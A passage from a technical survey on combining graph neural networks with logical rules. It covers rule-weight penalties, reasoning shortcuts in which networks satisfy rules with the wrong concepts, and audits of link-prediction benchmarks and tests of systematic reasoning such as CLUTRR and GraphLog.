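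Suppose the rule is poor and p is 0.3. Without the penalty, b is 0.3, so the network rejects every conclusion and is right 70% of the time. With λ = 1, b is 0.65, so the network accepts every conclusion, satisfies the rule completely and is right 30% of the time. It switches from rejecting to accepting at λ = 0.4. Even if the network can recognize an exception perfectly, b is λ/(1 + λ) for that exception, so the network gets it wrong whenever λ is above 1. λ therefore has to be chosen by accuracy on validation data, not by compliance alone.

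A learned rule weight may shrink towards zero. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (2020), an earlier paper on KENN, found that the learned weights on Citeseer were correlated with how often each rule held. But a weight also shrinks when the network already follows the rule, as Werner and colleagues saw with a GCN. Training the same correction layer on a network that ignores edges separates the two cases. If the weight is large there and near zero on the GNN, the rule is redundant for the GNN rather than false.

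This works because the weight in a correction layer changes the predictions, which training compares with the labels. If training could adjust λ in the loss, it could always reduce the loss by shrinking λ, and even a perfect rule would end up with no weight.

Weighted rules can also disagree with each other. Suppose the uncle rule, with weight 1.5, concludes that Carl is Ben's uncle. A second rule, with weight 1.0, says that nobody is the uncle of an older person, and Carl is younger than Ben. In a Markov logic network, the world where Carl is the uncle satisfies only the first rule, and the other world satisfies only the second:

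$$P(\text{uncle}) = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5}+e^{1.0}} = \frac{4.48}{4.48+2.72} \approx 0.62$$

A single rule of weight 0.5 would also give 0.62, and so would two opposing rules with weights 5.5 and 5.0. The probability therefore doesn't show whether the evidence is weak or strongly divided. A system should record the total weight on each side and send strongly divided cases to a person.

### Experiments with wrong rules and misleading neighbours

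Few experiments deliberately corrupt a rule and measure the effect on a GNN. Sarkar and Paul come closest, with shuffled rules that give each graph the values of another. On COLLAB and IMDB-B, these rules raised the log-loss by about a tenth, because an extra network that reads uninformative values can only overfit. The rules were structural counts, though, and a systematically wrong if-then rule could do more damage.

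Other tests use conflicts that already exist in the data. On Citeseer papers whose neighbours mostly had a different topic, Werner and colleagues found that the MLP could do better without the citation rule than with it. The correction layer has one weight per topic for the whole graph, so it cannot ignore the rule for a single paper whose neighbours have other topics. Sarkar and Paul's eleven node-classification graphs include five from a collection of graphs whose linked nodes often have different classes, but their median result for the belief-propagation layer does not show how GNNs did on those five.

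Researchers have also tested rule learners on data with wrong labels, but those tests do not add a known rule to a GNN. Anyone who depends on a rule can run the missing test by assigning random conclusions to a growing share of its groundings and retraining. As that share grows, the accuracy of a model that handles conflict well should fall to that of the GNN without the rule, but no lower.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

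A model can also satisfy every rule and get every label right while misreading the concepts in the rules. This is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network looks for the two concepts in camera images, but its training labels say only "stop" or "go". Suppose it learns to report a red light whenever it sees either one. It then stops correctly every time. Later, the designers add a rule for emergencies, under which the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians:

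| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |
| Red light | red light | stop (right) | go (right) |
| Both | red light | stop (right) | go (wrong) |
| Neither | nothing | go (right) | go (right) |

Accuracy on the original task cannot reveal the mistake. The car also gives wrong explanations, because it reports a red light when it has stopped for a person.

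The same can happen when a GNN predicts the predicates of a rule. Suppose that professors and administrators are staff, and that a GNN predicts "professor" and "administrator" for each person in a university graph. If the training labels cover only "staff", a network that classifies every member of staff as a professor still matches them perfectly. A later rule that professors may examine doctoral theses would then also allow administrators to do so. The citation rule is even less informative on its own, because it holds equally well under all 720 ways of renaming six topics, and also if the network labels every paper AI. Werner and colleagues avoid this problem because their training labels name the topics.

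Marconato and colleagues note that a network trained to add two digits could use the predicates meant for the left digit to describe the right one, unless it processes each image separately. Message passing may cause a similar confusion in a GNN. After one layer, the vectors of two linked nodes contain each other's features, so the network could attach a concept to the wrong node.

### Why training does not correct the mistake

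*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) explains that a shortcut is already an optimum of the training objective. Gradient descent therefore has no error left to correct, and more examples of the same kind do not help.

When the data don't show which concept caused a "stop" label, a network's prediction should ideally stay uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probability for every reading that the data cannot separate. Most systems can't represent this because they treat the concepts as independent. If a network gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, the probability that neither is present is 0.25, so the probability of "stop" is only 0.75. The loss is then −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29. It falls to zero only if one concept has probability 1, so training pushes the network toward certainty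 about one concept even when the data don't favor either.

### Checking whether the rules leave room for shortcuts

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, check before any training whether more than one assignment of meanings to the network's outputs satisfies all the rules. In their example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, with each digit used once. Under the rules, the first and last digits must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy both rules, but only one is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts.

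Checking only whether swapping two concepts breaks a rule is not enough, because a model may still satisfy every rule with the wrong concepts. For example, three outputs might each have to be one more than the one before, counting 0, 1, 2 and back to 0. Any swap breaks a rule, but (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are all valid.

Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists and is easy to verify, but no known efficient method can always prove that there are none. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is harder still. In practice, a logic solver searched for shortcuts in under a second on all eight tasks that Takemura and colleagues tried.

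Their repair algorithm finds a shortcut, picks an output where it differs from the intended meaning, and adds a rule that sets that output to its intended value. It repeats this until no shortcuts remain. In the four-digit example, setting the second output to 1 reduces the eight assignments to two, and setting the first to 0 leaves only the intended one.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if each concept occurs once | Rules added by repair |
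|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

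The repair started from the counts in the third column. For the last four tasks, the rules came from only two to eight made-up examples, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. Repair took few fixes for arithmetic, but on Kandinsky and BDD-OIA the algorithm had to fix every output, which amounts to a person labelling all the concepts. The two failures are puzzling, because each round fixes a new output, so a task with eight outputs should need at most eight rounds. Takemura and colleagues relate the failures to how hard it is to find the smallest repair, but this algorithm doesn't need the smallest one, so the cause may lie in how they encoded or ran the tests.

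### What the symmetries of a rule predict

Some shortcuts differ from one another only in how the values are named. In the counting example, renaming 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 turns each valid assignment into another, so one label is enough to remove both shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues define these symmetries with a single renaming that applies to every output.

That definition does not fit tasks whose outputs are of different kinds, as Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*. In CLE4EVR, for example, colours and shapes have different numbers of values. If a user pads the lists of values to equal length, symmetry fails to explain 90.91% of the pairs of solutions in the analysis, and the result changes with the order of the attributes in a configuration file. Allowing each output its own renaming reduces the figure to 0%.

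The corrected analysis also predicted where trained networks go wrong. In digit-arithmetic tasks, all 94 shortcuts that Xu observed occurred when the product of two digits was 0. A product of 0 means that one digit is 0 but doesn't determine the other. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of 0, all the shortcuts occurred at 7 instead. Labelled concepts are most needed for rules like these, in which one value can make the others irrelevant. Rules with "or" are another example, as in the traffic rule, because one true condition is enough to satisfy them.

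### Remedies and their results

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) present MatLP, a method that writes the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one fact or its negation. A violated rule derives a special fact that must be false, and the resulting error goes directly to the network outputs that caused the violation.

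They first tested rules that a network can satisfy by predicting that the premise is false. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and supplied the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when rotated, it is a 6". The table gives percentages on the test images. The middle column covers rotated 6s, which look like 9s, so a high percentage there is a sign that the network is wrongly predicting that the premise is false.

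| Method | 6s recognized | Rotated 6s not read as 9 | Accuracy, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.0 | 33.0 | 88.4 |
| Semantic loss | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| MatLP | 92.3 | 77.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.7 | 35.0 | 97.0 |

MatLP learned the 6, though it still avoided reading most rotated 6s as 9. DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, did better on the missing digit here and in two of three variations of the test.

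The second test, MNIST-Half, used pairs of digits from 0 to 4, labelled with their sums. Training on four sums (0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4) leaves two shortcuts, and with either one the model misreads every 2, 3 and 4. The table shows digit accuracy as the researchers added more sums. NeurASP combines a network with a logic solver, and LTN uses fuzzy logic.

| Sums in training | MatLP | NeurASP, listed pairs | NeurASP, arithmetic | LTN |
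|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 19.1% |
| Plus 0 + 2 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 41.1% | 19.1% |
| Plus 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 19.1% |

A network that reads only the 0s and 1s correctly, as the shortcuts do, scores the 41%. Adding 0 + 2 is logically enough to remove both shortcuts, but MatLP reached only 68.3% and LTN did not improve at all, so an unambiguous set of rules does not guarantee that training finds the intended meaning. The rules in MatLP and in the first version of NeurASP also specify the digits behind each sum. For example, "a sum of 5 is a 2 and a 3" adds information that arithmetic doesn't provide, since 1 + 4 is also 5. DeepStochLog, which did so well on the missing 6, never scored above 1.0% on this test.

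Labelling a few concepts is a more direct remedy. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, label one image per concept and use the network's vector for it as a prototype. The network classifies each new image by its distance to the prototypes, so an image that looks like the labelled 8 is likely to count as an 8 even if another digit would also satisfy the rule. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes raised the concept F1 score of DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic system, from 4% to 96%. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the training data without using prototypes gave a score of 1%.

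The gains were smaller on real driving scenes. With 126 labelled images, the F1 score rose only from 8% to 16%. Every concept also needs a labelled example. On Kandinsky-style images of shapes, the score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no label, and to 42% when two had none.

These tests used images, and a GNN could behave differently because message passing blends each node's features with those of its neighbours. Still, labelling one or a few nodes for each predicate is a sensible first step, since it takes little work and allows a direct check of whether the network has learned the right concepts. Without labels, it helps to train several networks from different starting weights. If their final labels match but their predicates differ, they have probably found different shortcuts.

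### Symptoms, causes and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An outside source confirms most of the "violations" | Missing facts | Treat them as unknown, not false |
| One entity breaks several rules | Wrong record | Check and correct the record |
| Violations share a feature | True exceptions | Add a condition to the rule |
| The rule holds no more often than for random pairs | Bad rule | Drop it |
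| Compliance rises while validation accuracy falls | Loss weight too high | Lower λ |
| A learned weight is near zero | False or redundant rule | Retrain the layer on a network that ignores edges |
| Probability near 0.5 although strong rules apply | Rules that disagree | Record the weight on each side and review the case |
| The network almost never predicts a rule's premise | Denial of the premise | Label some examples where the premise is true |
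| Labels are right but predicates are wrong | Reasoning shortcut | Label at least one example of each predicate |

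## Measuring gains on link prediction

Claims that rules help a knowledge-graph model are often based on a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 in a ranking score. Evaluation choices unrelated to rules can change the score by far more.

### How the standard test works

To build a test set, researchers hide some of a graph's facts. For each hidden fact, such as uncle(Carl, Ben), the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible answer to two queries, uncle(Carl, ?) and uncle(?, Ben).

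The program then removes the other known correct answers, a step called filtering. Suppose the graph also records that Carl is Lea's uncle, and the model ranks Lea first and Ben second. Lea is also a correct answer, so the program deletes her from the list and Ben's rank becomes 1.

Two averages over all the questions are common. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the rank, and Hits@10 is the share of ranks that are 10 or better. For three questions with ranks 1, 3 and 20:

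$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{3}\Big(1+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{20}\Big) \approx 0.46 \qquad \text{Hits@10} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

MRR depends mostly on the top few ranks. With three test queries, moving the second answer from rank 3 to rank 2 raises MRR by 0.056, while moving the third from rank 20 to rank 10 raises it by only 0.017. Hits@10 stays the same after the first change and rises to 1 after the second.

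The usual inductive tests come from FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, with four versions of each. The model trains on one piece of the graph, then predicts missing links in another piece with the same relations, using that piece's recorded facts.

### Ties between candidates

Suppose a model gives 100 candidates the same score, and one of them is right.

| Place of the right answer among the ties | Rank | Reciprocal rank |
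|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.00 |
| Average position | 50.5 | 0.02 |
| Random position | 50.5 on average | 0.05 on average |
| Last | 100 | 0.01 |

A model that has learned nothing can therefore get a perfect score. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth et al., 2019) found this problem in published work. In two neural models, ConvKB and CapsE, the activation function set about 90% of the neurons to zero, so many facts got identical scores. For one question, 8,520 wrong candidates tied with the right answer. The table gives MRR on FB15k-237.

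| Model | Right answer first | Random position | Right answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvKB | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

CapsE had appeared to beat RotatE easily, but it scored less than half as much as RotatE when ties were broken fairly. KBAT's score fell from 0.518 to 0.157 once its code no longer leaked test facts into training.

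Sun and colleagues recommended placing the correct answer at a random position among tied candidates, and *MLMLM* (2020), which uses a language model for link prediction, adopted this within a year. Practice still varied in 2026, when Cheng and colleagues used the most favourable position and *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin) used the least favourable. The choice matters most for rule learners because their scores often tie.

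### Test facts that repeat training facts

FB15k and WN18, the older versions of the standard graphs, store many facts twice. In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) sorted the relations in the FB15k test set and counted 798 with a reverse, such as "directed" and "directed by", and 118 that duplicate another relation in the same or the opposite direction. Another 78 link nearly every entity in one group to every entity in another, as "has a temperature record for" would link every city to every month. That left 106 relations. The people who built the graph entered both directions of a reversed relation together, so nobody needs to predict one from the other.

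FB15k-237 and WN18RR, which leave out the reversed relations, already existed by then, and the audit strengthened the case for using them. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) describes them as still the standard tests. They still contain easy patterns, though. WN18RR keeps symmetric relations, and Méroué and colleagues found that for 36% of its test questions, the training graph contains the same fact with the two entities swapped. The rule r(x, y) → r(y, x) proposes the right answer to all of these. A method that adds rules should therefore report its gain on WN18RR with and without symmetry rules.

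### Scrambling the graph

*Rethinking Graph Convolutional Networks in Knowledge Graph Completion* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GNNs of the R-GCN type benefit from the graph. The researchers replaced the second entity of every fact with a random one during message passing, and left the training and test questions unchanged. On FB15k-237, an R-GCN with DistMult scored 0.332 with the real edges and 0.331 with the random ones. CompGCN with the ConvE scoring function fell from 0.353 to 0.351. One network improved with the random edges, from 0.272 to 0.325.

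The GNNs beat DistMult alone, which scored 0.279 in the same set-up, but the gain came from the transformation that each layer applies to a node's vector, since a linear transformation that used no neighbours gave similar gains. Li, Shomer and colleagues (2022), in *Are Message Passing Neural Networks Really Helpful for Knowledge Graph Completion?*, reached a similar conclusion with plain MLPs, and found that the scoring function and the loss mattered much more.

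These networks compute the two entities' vectors separately, and the test with random edges did not cover NBFNet. NBFNet's only information about a candidate comes from the paths that reach it, so scrambling the edges should ruin its predictions. Later work responded to the audits by choosing neighbours more carefully. *Context Pooling* (Su, Wang and Miao, 2025) keeps only the neighbours whose relations tend to occur with the relation in the query, and reports the best results in 42 of 48 settings.

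### Shortcuts in the inductive tests

Many inductive tests rank the right answer against only 50 randomly chosen entities. Suppose 200 of the 14,541 entities in FB15k-237 outscore the right answer, so its true rank is 201 and its reciprocal rank is 0.005. A random sample of 50 contains, on average, 0.7 of those 200. About half the time it contains none, so the right answer ranks first. Across such samples, the expected reciprocal rank is 0.72, and the right answer almost certainly counts as a success under Hits@10.

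Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction*, built a baseline to exploit this. It learns only which kinds of entity fit a relation. For example, one of its rules could be that anybody who was born somewhere might be married to somebody, without specifying whom. The table gives Hits@10 averaged over the four inductive versions of FB15k-237.

| Method | Against 50 random entities | Against all entities |
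|---|---|---|
| Type-only baseline | 0.938 | 0.300 |
| NodePiece (GNN) | 0.926 | 0.450 |
| NBFNet | 0.921 | 0.664 |
| AnyBURL (mined rules) | 0.753 | 0.584 |

The baseline ranked first among 14 methods in the sampled test, and AnyBURL's gap to NBFNet shrank from 17 points to 8 in the full test. Sampling began as a way to save time, since GraIL needs 10 hours to rank all entities on one of the larger versions. For slow methods, Ott and colleagues published sets of 50 wrong answers of a suitable type, such as other artists when the answer is an artist.

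*Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Revolinsky and Tang, 2024) reports a second shortcut that still works under full ranking. The shortcut is to score candidates with personalized PageRank, which measures how often a random walk that keeps returning to the question's entity visits each node. This score ignores the names of relations, so it gives the same ranking for Carl's nephews as for his employers. It put the right answer in the top ten only 2.7% of the time on FB15k-237, but 42.7% of the time on the four inductive versions. Cutting small pieces out of a graph removes many connections, which pushes wrong candidates farther from the question's entity. Right answers usually stay close because they have several short paths to it.

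Shomer and colleagues made new test graphs by dividing each original into densely connected parts with few links between them. On WN18RR, PageRank's average fell from 66.0% to 45.1%, about its level on the full graph. Neural LP fell from 67.6% to 26.4% and NBFNet from 72.2% to 52.5%. NBFNet therefore beat PageRank, which does not use relations, by only about seven points there. On CoDEx-M, NBFNet scored 43.6% against PageRank's 11.2%, so that graph is a better test of reasoning.

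Later papers have adopted the corrections unevenly. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues, 2026) uses the new graphs, but it ranks each correct answer against 50 random entities and copies the scores of rival methods from the earlier paper. On one WN18RR graph, it reports 75.9% for its own method, 29.4% for NBFNet and 4.8% for NodePiece, although random guessing among 51 candidates would score about 20%. The copied scores must come from a much longer list of candidates, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

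### Rule learners, GNNs and hybrids

Méroué and colleagues compared twelve models under one protocol, with 20 random seeds for each. The table shows the MRR of six of them, averaged over the 20 runs. The figure in brackets is the MRR calculated from the best rank that any of the 20 runs achieved for each question.

| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx (embeddings) | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.35 (0.46) | 0.46 (0.60) |
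| RESCAL (embeddings) | 0.50 (0.59) | 0.36 (0.52) | 0.40 (0.54) |
| AMIE (mined rules) | 0.43 (0.43) | 0.20 (0.20) | 0.23 (0.23) |
| AnyBURL (mined rules) | 0.48 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.34) | 0.30 (0.31) |
| Neural LP (learned rules) | 0.34 (0.53) | 0.21 (0.38) | 0.27 (0.44) |
| NBFNet (GNN) | 0.59 (0.68) | 0.41 (0.58) | 0.36 (0.53) |

NBFNet leads clearly on the first two graphs. Its weak result on CoDEx-S may be due to settings borrowed from FB15k-237. The rule miners ran with default settings and the least favourable treatment of ties, so their scores are probably too low. The WN18RR scores are higher than usual because Méroué and colleagues dropped the 210 of 3,134 test facts that mention an entity missing from training. This is enough to explain why NBFNet scores 0.59 here and 0.551 in its own paper.

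Rule learners can close much of the gap with better scoring. Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules*, attribute the gap to two practices, leaving implausible entities unranked and scoring each candidate by its single best path. Variants that changed these practices came close to NBFNet, and one that used the whole graph consistently beat it. *A\*Net and NBFNet Learn Negative Patterns on Knowledge Graphs* (2024) attributes about half of the remaining difference on each standard graph to one negative pattern, meaning a regularity that counts against a candidate. Such a pattern might be that a person with a recorded birthplace has no second one. Mined rules normally only add support for candidates, but their results improved when the researchers added the pattern.

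The hybrid RulE, by Tang and colleagues, beat NBFNet by about 0.10 in MRR on the small Kinship graph but lost to it on FB15k-237, WN18RR and UMLS. A newer hybrid, CPSR, hides edges from a GNN according to how often their relation occurs with the relation in the query. *Cumulative Path-Level Semantic Reasoning for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average MRR of 0.72 for CPSR over the four inductive versions of WN18RR, compared with 0.63 for A\*Net, a faster relative of NBFNet, and 0.58 for the rule miner RuleN. On the FB15k-237 versions, CPSR and A\*Net both average 0.48 and RuleN averages 0.42.

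The table in that paper also puts RuleN well above NBFNet on FB15k-237 (0.42 against 0.33), whereas Ott and colleagues found NBFNet ahead of the similar AnyBURL when they ran both themselves. NBFNet's low figure probably comes from a poor set-up. The rules explain only part of CPSR's lead. On the fourth version of WN18RR, CPSR scored 0.764 with the rule-based hiding of edges and 0.733 without it, while A\*Net scored 0.661, so the rules contributed about 0.03 of the 0.10 lead.

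### Models pretrained on other graphs

NBFNet learns weights for particular relations, so a network trained on families can't be used on a graph of proteins. ULTRA, which Galkin, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by building a second graph whose nodes are the relations. Its edges record how two relations connect, for instance that entities at the end of "brother" are often at the start of "parent". A relation's vector depends only on its position in that graph, so a trained ULTRA can answer questions about a graph where every entity and relation is new, without further training. *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) calls this zero-shot link prediction.

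On Shomer and colleagues' repaired tests, ULTRA did about as well as the best trained model on graphs with new entities, and much better on graphs that also had new relations. Their comparison included only one rule learner, Neural LP, which scored below PageRank on both WN18RR graphs.

*Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) compares ULTRA with two of its successors, Motif and Ultra+, and tests whether a larger set of connection patterns between relations improves zero-shot predictions across 51 graphs. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) instead uses a plain GAT and turns each fact into a node of its own, so that a fixed set of edge types can describe any graph. Trained for 30 minutes on a graph of 4,245 facts, the GAT scored on average 0.004 above the researchers' own run of ULTRA over 25 tests, and 0.012 below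 ULTRA's published results. The two sets of ULTRA scores thus differ by more than either differs from the GAT's.

### How far the models agree

The bracketed scores in the table of twelve-model results are an upper limit, which the paper calls an oracle. No real system could reach them by choosing among the runs, because choosing the best run for each question requires knowing the answer. Méroué and colleagues interpret the large gains as evidence that different runs capture different knowledge, but some of the gain must be luck. If an answer lands at rank 1, 2 or 3 by chance in every run, a single run averages a reciprocal rank of 0.61, while the best of 20 runs is almost certain to reach 1, even though all the runs have the same knowledge.

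Combining different kinds of model gained little over combining runs of one model. On FB15k-237, 24 runs spread over all twelve models had an oracle score of 0.58, the same as 20 runs of NBFNet. Rules added nothing visible either, since 20 runs of the ten neural models had the same oracle scores on all three graphs as the 24 runs that included the rule miners AMIE and AnyBURL. Better-tuned rule miners might contribute more, but this result weakens the common argument that rules find answers neural models miss.

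For 38% of the FB15k-237 questions, no model ranked the right answer first, even with 20 attempts each. The answers to these questions had typically appeared 5 times with the same relation in training, compared with 966 times for questions that nearly every run got right. The hard questions also had more valid answers, typically 27 compared with 1. Overall MRR therefore largely reflects how well a model handles popular answers, so a rule that recovers rare ones could be valuable but barely change it.

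### A fair test of a rule's contribution

Researchers have no common procedure for isolating what rules contribute. *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs* (Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi) describes the evaluation of neurosymbolic systems as fragmented and the systems as hard to compare. The audits suggest five requirements, all to be applied with full ranking and a stated treatment of ties.

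1. **The same network without the rule.** It should have the same size and the same amount of tuning, and the researchers should run it themselves. They should also report results separately for the questions where the rule's body matches, since a rule that applies to 2% of questions can hardly change the overall average.

2. **A shuffled-rule placebo.** If the uncle rule concludes uncle(Carl, Ben) and uncle(Dan, Finn), the placebo concludes uncle(Carl, Finn) and uncle(Dan, Ben). It has as many conclusions as the real rule and mentions the same people equally often. If it helps as much, the gain came from extra parameters or from knowing which entities are common. The random edges in the GNN audit worked the same way, as did the shuffled structural rules of Sarkar and Paul.

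3. **A tuned rule-only baseline.** A rule miner with default settings makes any hybrid look good. The baseline needs enough mining time, a sensible way of combining several rules, and the same rules that the hybrid uses.

4. **Several seeds.** Nine of the 20 Neural LP runs on FB15k-237 failed to converge, so a single run could give almost any result. Most other models varied by less than 0.01 in MRR, and five seeds are usually enough for them. On small test sets, the choice of questions adds more noise. The smallest inductive version of FB15k-237 has 205 test facts, or 410 questions, and a Hits@10 of 60% there has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

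5. **Cost.** Mining, training and answering time all count, along with the number of rules. Long rule lists are a particular burden on limited hardware, as Eiter and colleagues point out, so a gain of 0.005 may not be worth it.

Passing all five shows that the rules improve the ranking, but not that the network obeys them.

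## Testing reasoning on problems harder than the training ones

A model can score well on link prediction by using any regularity that helps it guess, including which answers are popular and which types of entity fit a relation. Tests of systematic reasoning try to remove these aids. The designer chooses a set of rules and generates many small graphs that obey them, each with new entities. The model never receives the rules, but every answer follows with certainty from them and the facts. The training problems illustrate each rule, while the test problems combine the rules in longer chains or new ways.

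A model that predicts links well can still fail on problems harder than the ones it was trained on. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) compares NBFNet with the paper's own network, EpiGNN. After training on chains of up to four family relations, NBFNet predicted the right relation for 53% of ten-relation chains and EpiGNN for 98%. But NBFNet did better than EpiGNN at link prediction with entities not seen in training, on six of the eight versions of WN18RR and FB15k-237.

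*When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) cites this comparison as evidence that models good at one task tend to do worse at the other. The comparison does show that a good link predictor may reason badly, but it gives little evidence that a good reasoner predicts links badly. NBFNet led in link prediction on six of the eight versions, but by only 1.4 to 5.1 points, and EpiGNN led by 8.3 points on one of the other two. The link prediction tests also ranked each right answer against just 50 random entities, which is an unreliable method.

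### Family chains of up to ten relations

The most popular test is *CLUTRR* (2019), which consists of short stories about families. The model must predict how two people in a story are related, and no person in a test story appears in training. Studies of GNNs usually supply each story's facts as a graph instead of the text. In the standard version, the chain of relations connecting the two people has two to four links in training and five to ten in testing. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a harder version in the last column.

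| Method | 5 relations | 7 relations | 10 relations | 10 relations, trained on up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5 (rule learner) | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Conditional theorem prover | 99 | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| EpiGNN | 99 | 99 | 98 | 85 |
| Edge transformer | 99 | 99 | 92 | 55 |
| LSTM (sequence model) | 98 | 89 | 78 | 75 |
| NBFNet | 83 | 58 | 53 | 31 |
| R-GCN | 97 | 60 | 45 | 38 |

R5 learns rules that merge two neighbouring relations into one, and it searches for a good order in which to apply them. A conditional theorem prover works backwards from the question, using a learned filter to pick which rules to try at each step. An edge transformer keeps a vector for every pair of entities. It updates the vector for (a, c) by attending, for each third entity x, to the vectors for (a, x) and (x, c).

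The standard test has about 140 stories for each length, so gaps of one or two points at the top of the table mean little. In the last column, the results for R5, the theorem prover and the LSTM come from a smaller version of the dataset, with 10,094 training examples instead of 35,394. R5 still did best, which fits Khalid and Schockaert's explanation that rule learners need less data. The theorem prover's figures come from its original paper because Khalid and Schockaert could not reproduce them.

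The difficulty depends partly on the order in which a model combines relations. Suppose a model must work out how Ann is related to her father's father's brother's daughter's brother's mother. A network that works outwards from Ann reaches the daughter after four relations and needs a concept for a grandfather's niece, which the training stories may not include. Working from the other end is easier, because the daughter's brother's mother is the wife of the grandfather's brother. She is therefore the aunt of Ann's father and Ann's great-aunt.

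### How EpiGNN keeps a long chain on track

EpiGNN also marks the source entity, but its vectors have a fixed meaning. Each entity's vector is a probability distribution over the possible relations between the source and that entity. These are abstract relations that training defines, and the ones in the data are mixtures of them. A message along an edge is

$$\phi(f, r) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i\, r_j\, a_{ij}$$

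Here f_i is the probability that the source has relation i to the sender, r_j is the weight of relation j in the edge's learned vector, and the vector a_ij is a learned distribution over the results of combining i with j. If Carl is certainly Ann's brother and Ann is certainly Ben's parent, only one term of the sum is nonzero, and its a_ij should put all the probability on "uncle".

Every message is a distribution over the same relations, so the tenth step has the same kind of input as the first. When Khalid and Schockaert removed this restriction, average accuracy on CLUTRR fell from 99% to 36%. Replacing the formula with a small neural network followed by DistMult lowered it to 29%. This extra freedom may still help a link predictor learn the statistical patterns of a graph.

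EpiGNN also runs backwards from the target and joins the two passes at entities along the path, to deal with the order in which relations are combined. With the forward pass alone, accuracy on ten-relation chains was 82%. In tests with longer chains, accuracy jumped once the model had as many layers as the chain had relations, so the designer has to know roughly how long the test problems will be.

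CLUTRR is now essentially solved for models that receive the graph. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) presents a layer that, like the edge transformer, keeps a state for every pair of entities. For each pair, it counts the third entities that pass learned yes-or-no tests. It then passes on only whether one count is larger than another or equal to it, so small numerical errors cannot build up from round to round. The layer answered every test story of five to ten relations correctly and learned exactly the benchmark's 62 rules.

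The task is harder when the model has to read the stories as text. A language model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.3% of the test stories correctly without the layer and 64.6% with it attached. The best reasoning model in Mohsenvand's comparison reached 73.2%.

### New sets of rules

*Evaluating Logical Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) introduced GraphLog, a set of 57 artificial worlds, each with its own rules. The test graphs are about as large as the training graphs, but a model must apply the rules in new combinations. Sinha and colleagues found that how well a GNN generalizes depends strongly on the variety of rules in its training data.

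Khalid and Schockaert tested models on five hard GraphLog worlds, with 5,000 training graphs per world. On average, R5 scored 75%, EpiGNN 72%, the edge transformer 60%, the conditional theorem prover 55% and the R-GCN 54%. The theorem prover had been nearly perfect on CLUTRR, so its success with one set of family rules did not carry over. GraphLog is also noisier than CLUTRR, which probably lowers every score.

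### Evidence from several paths

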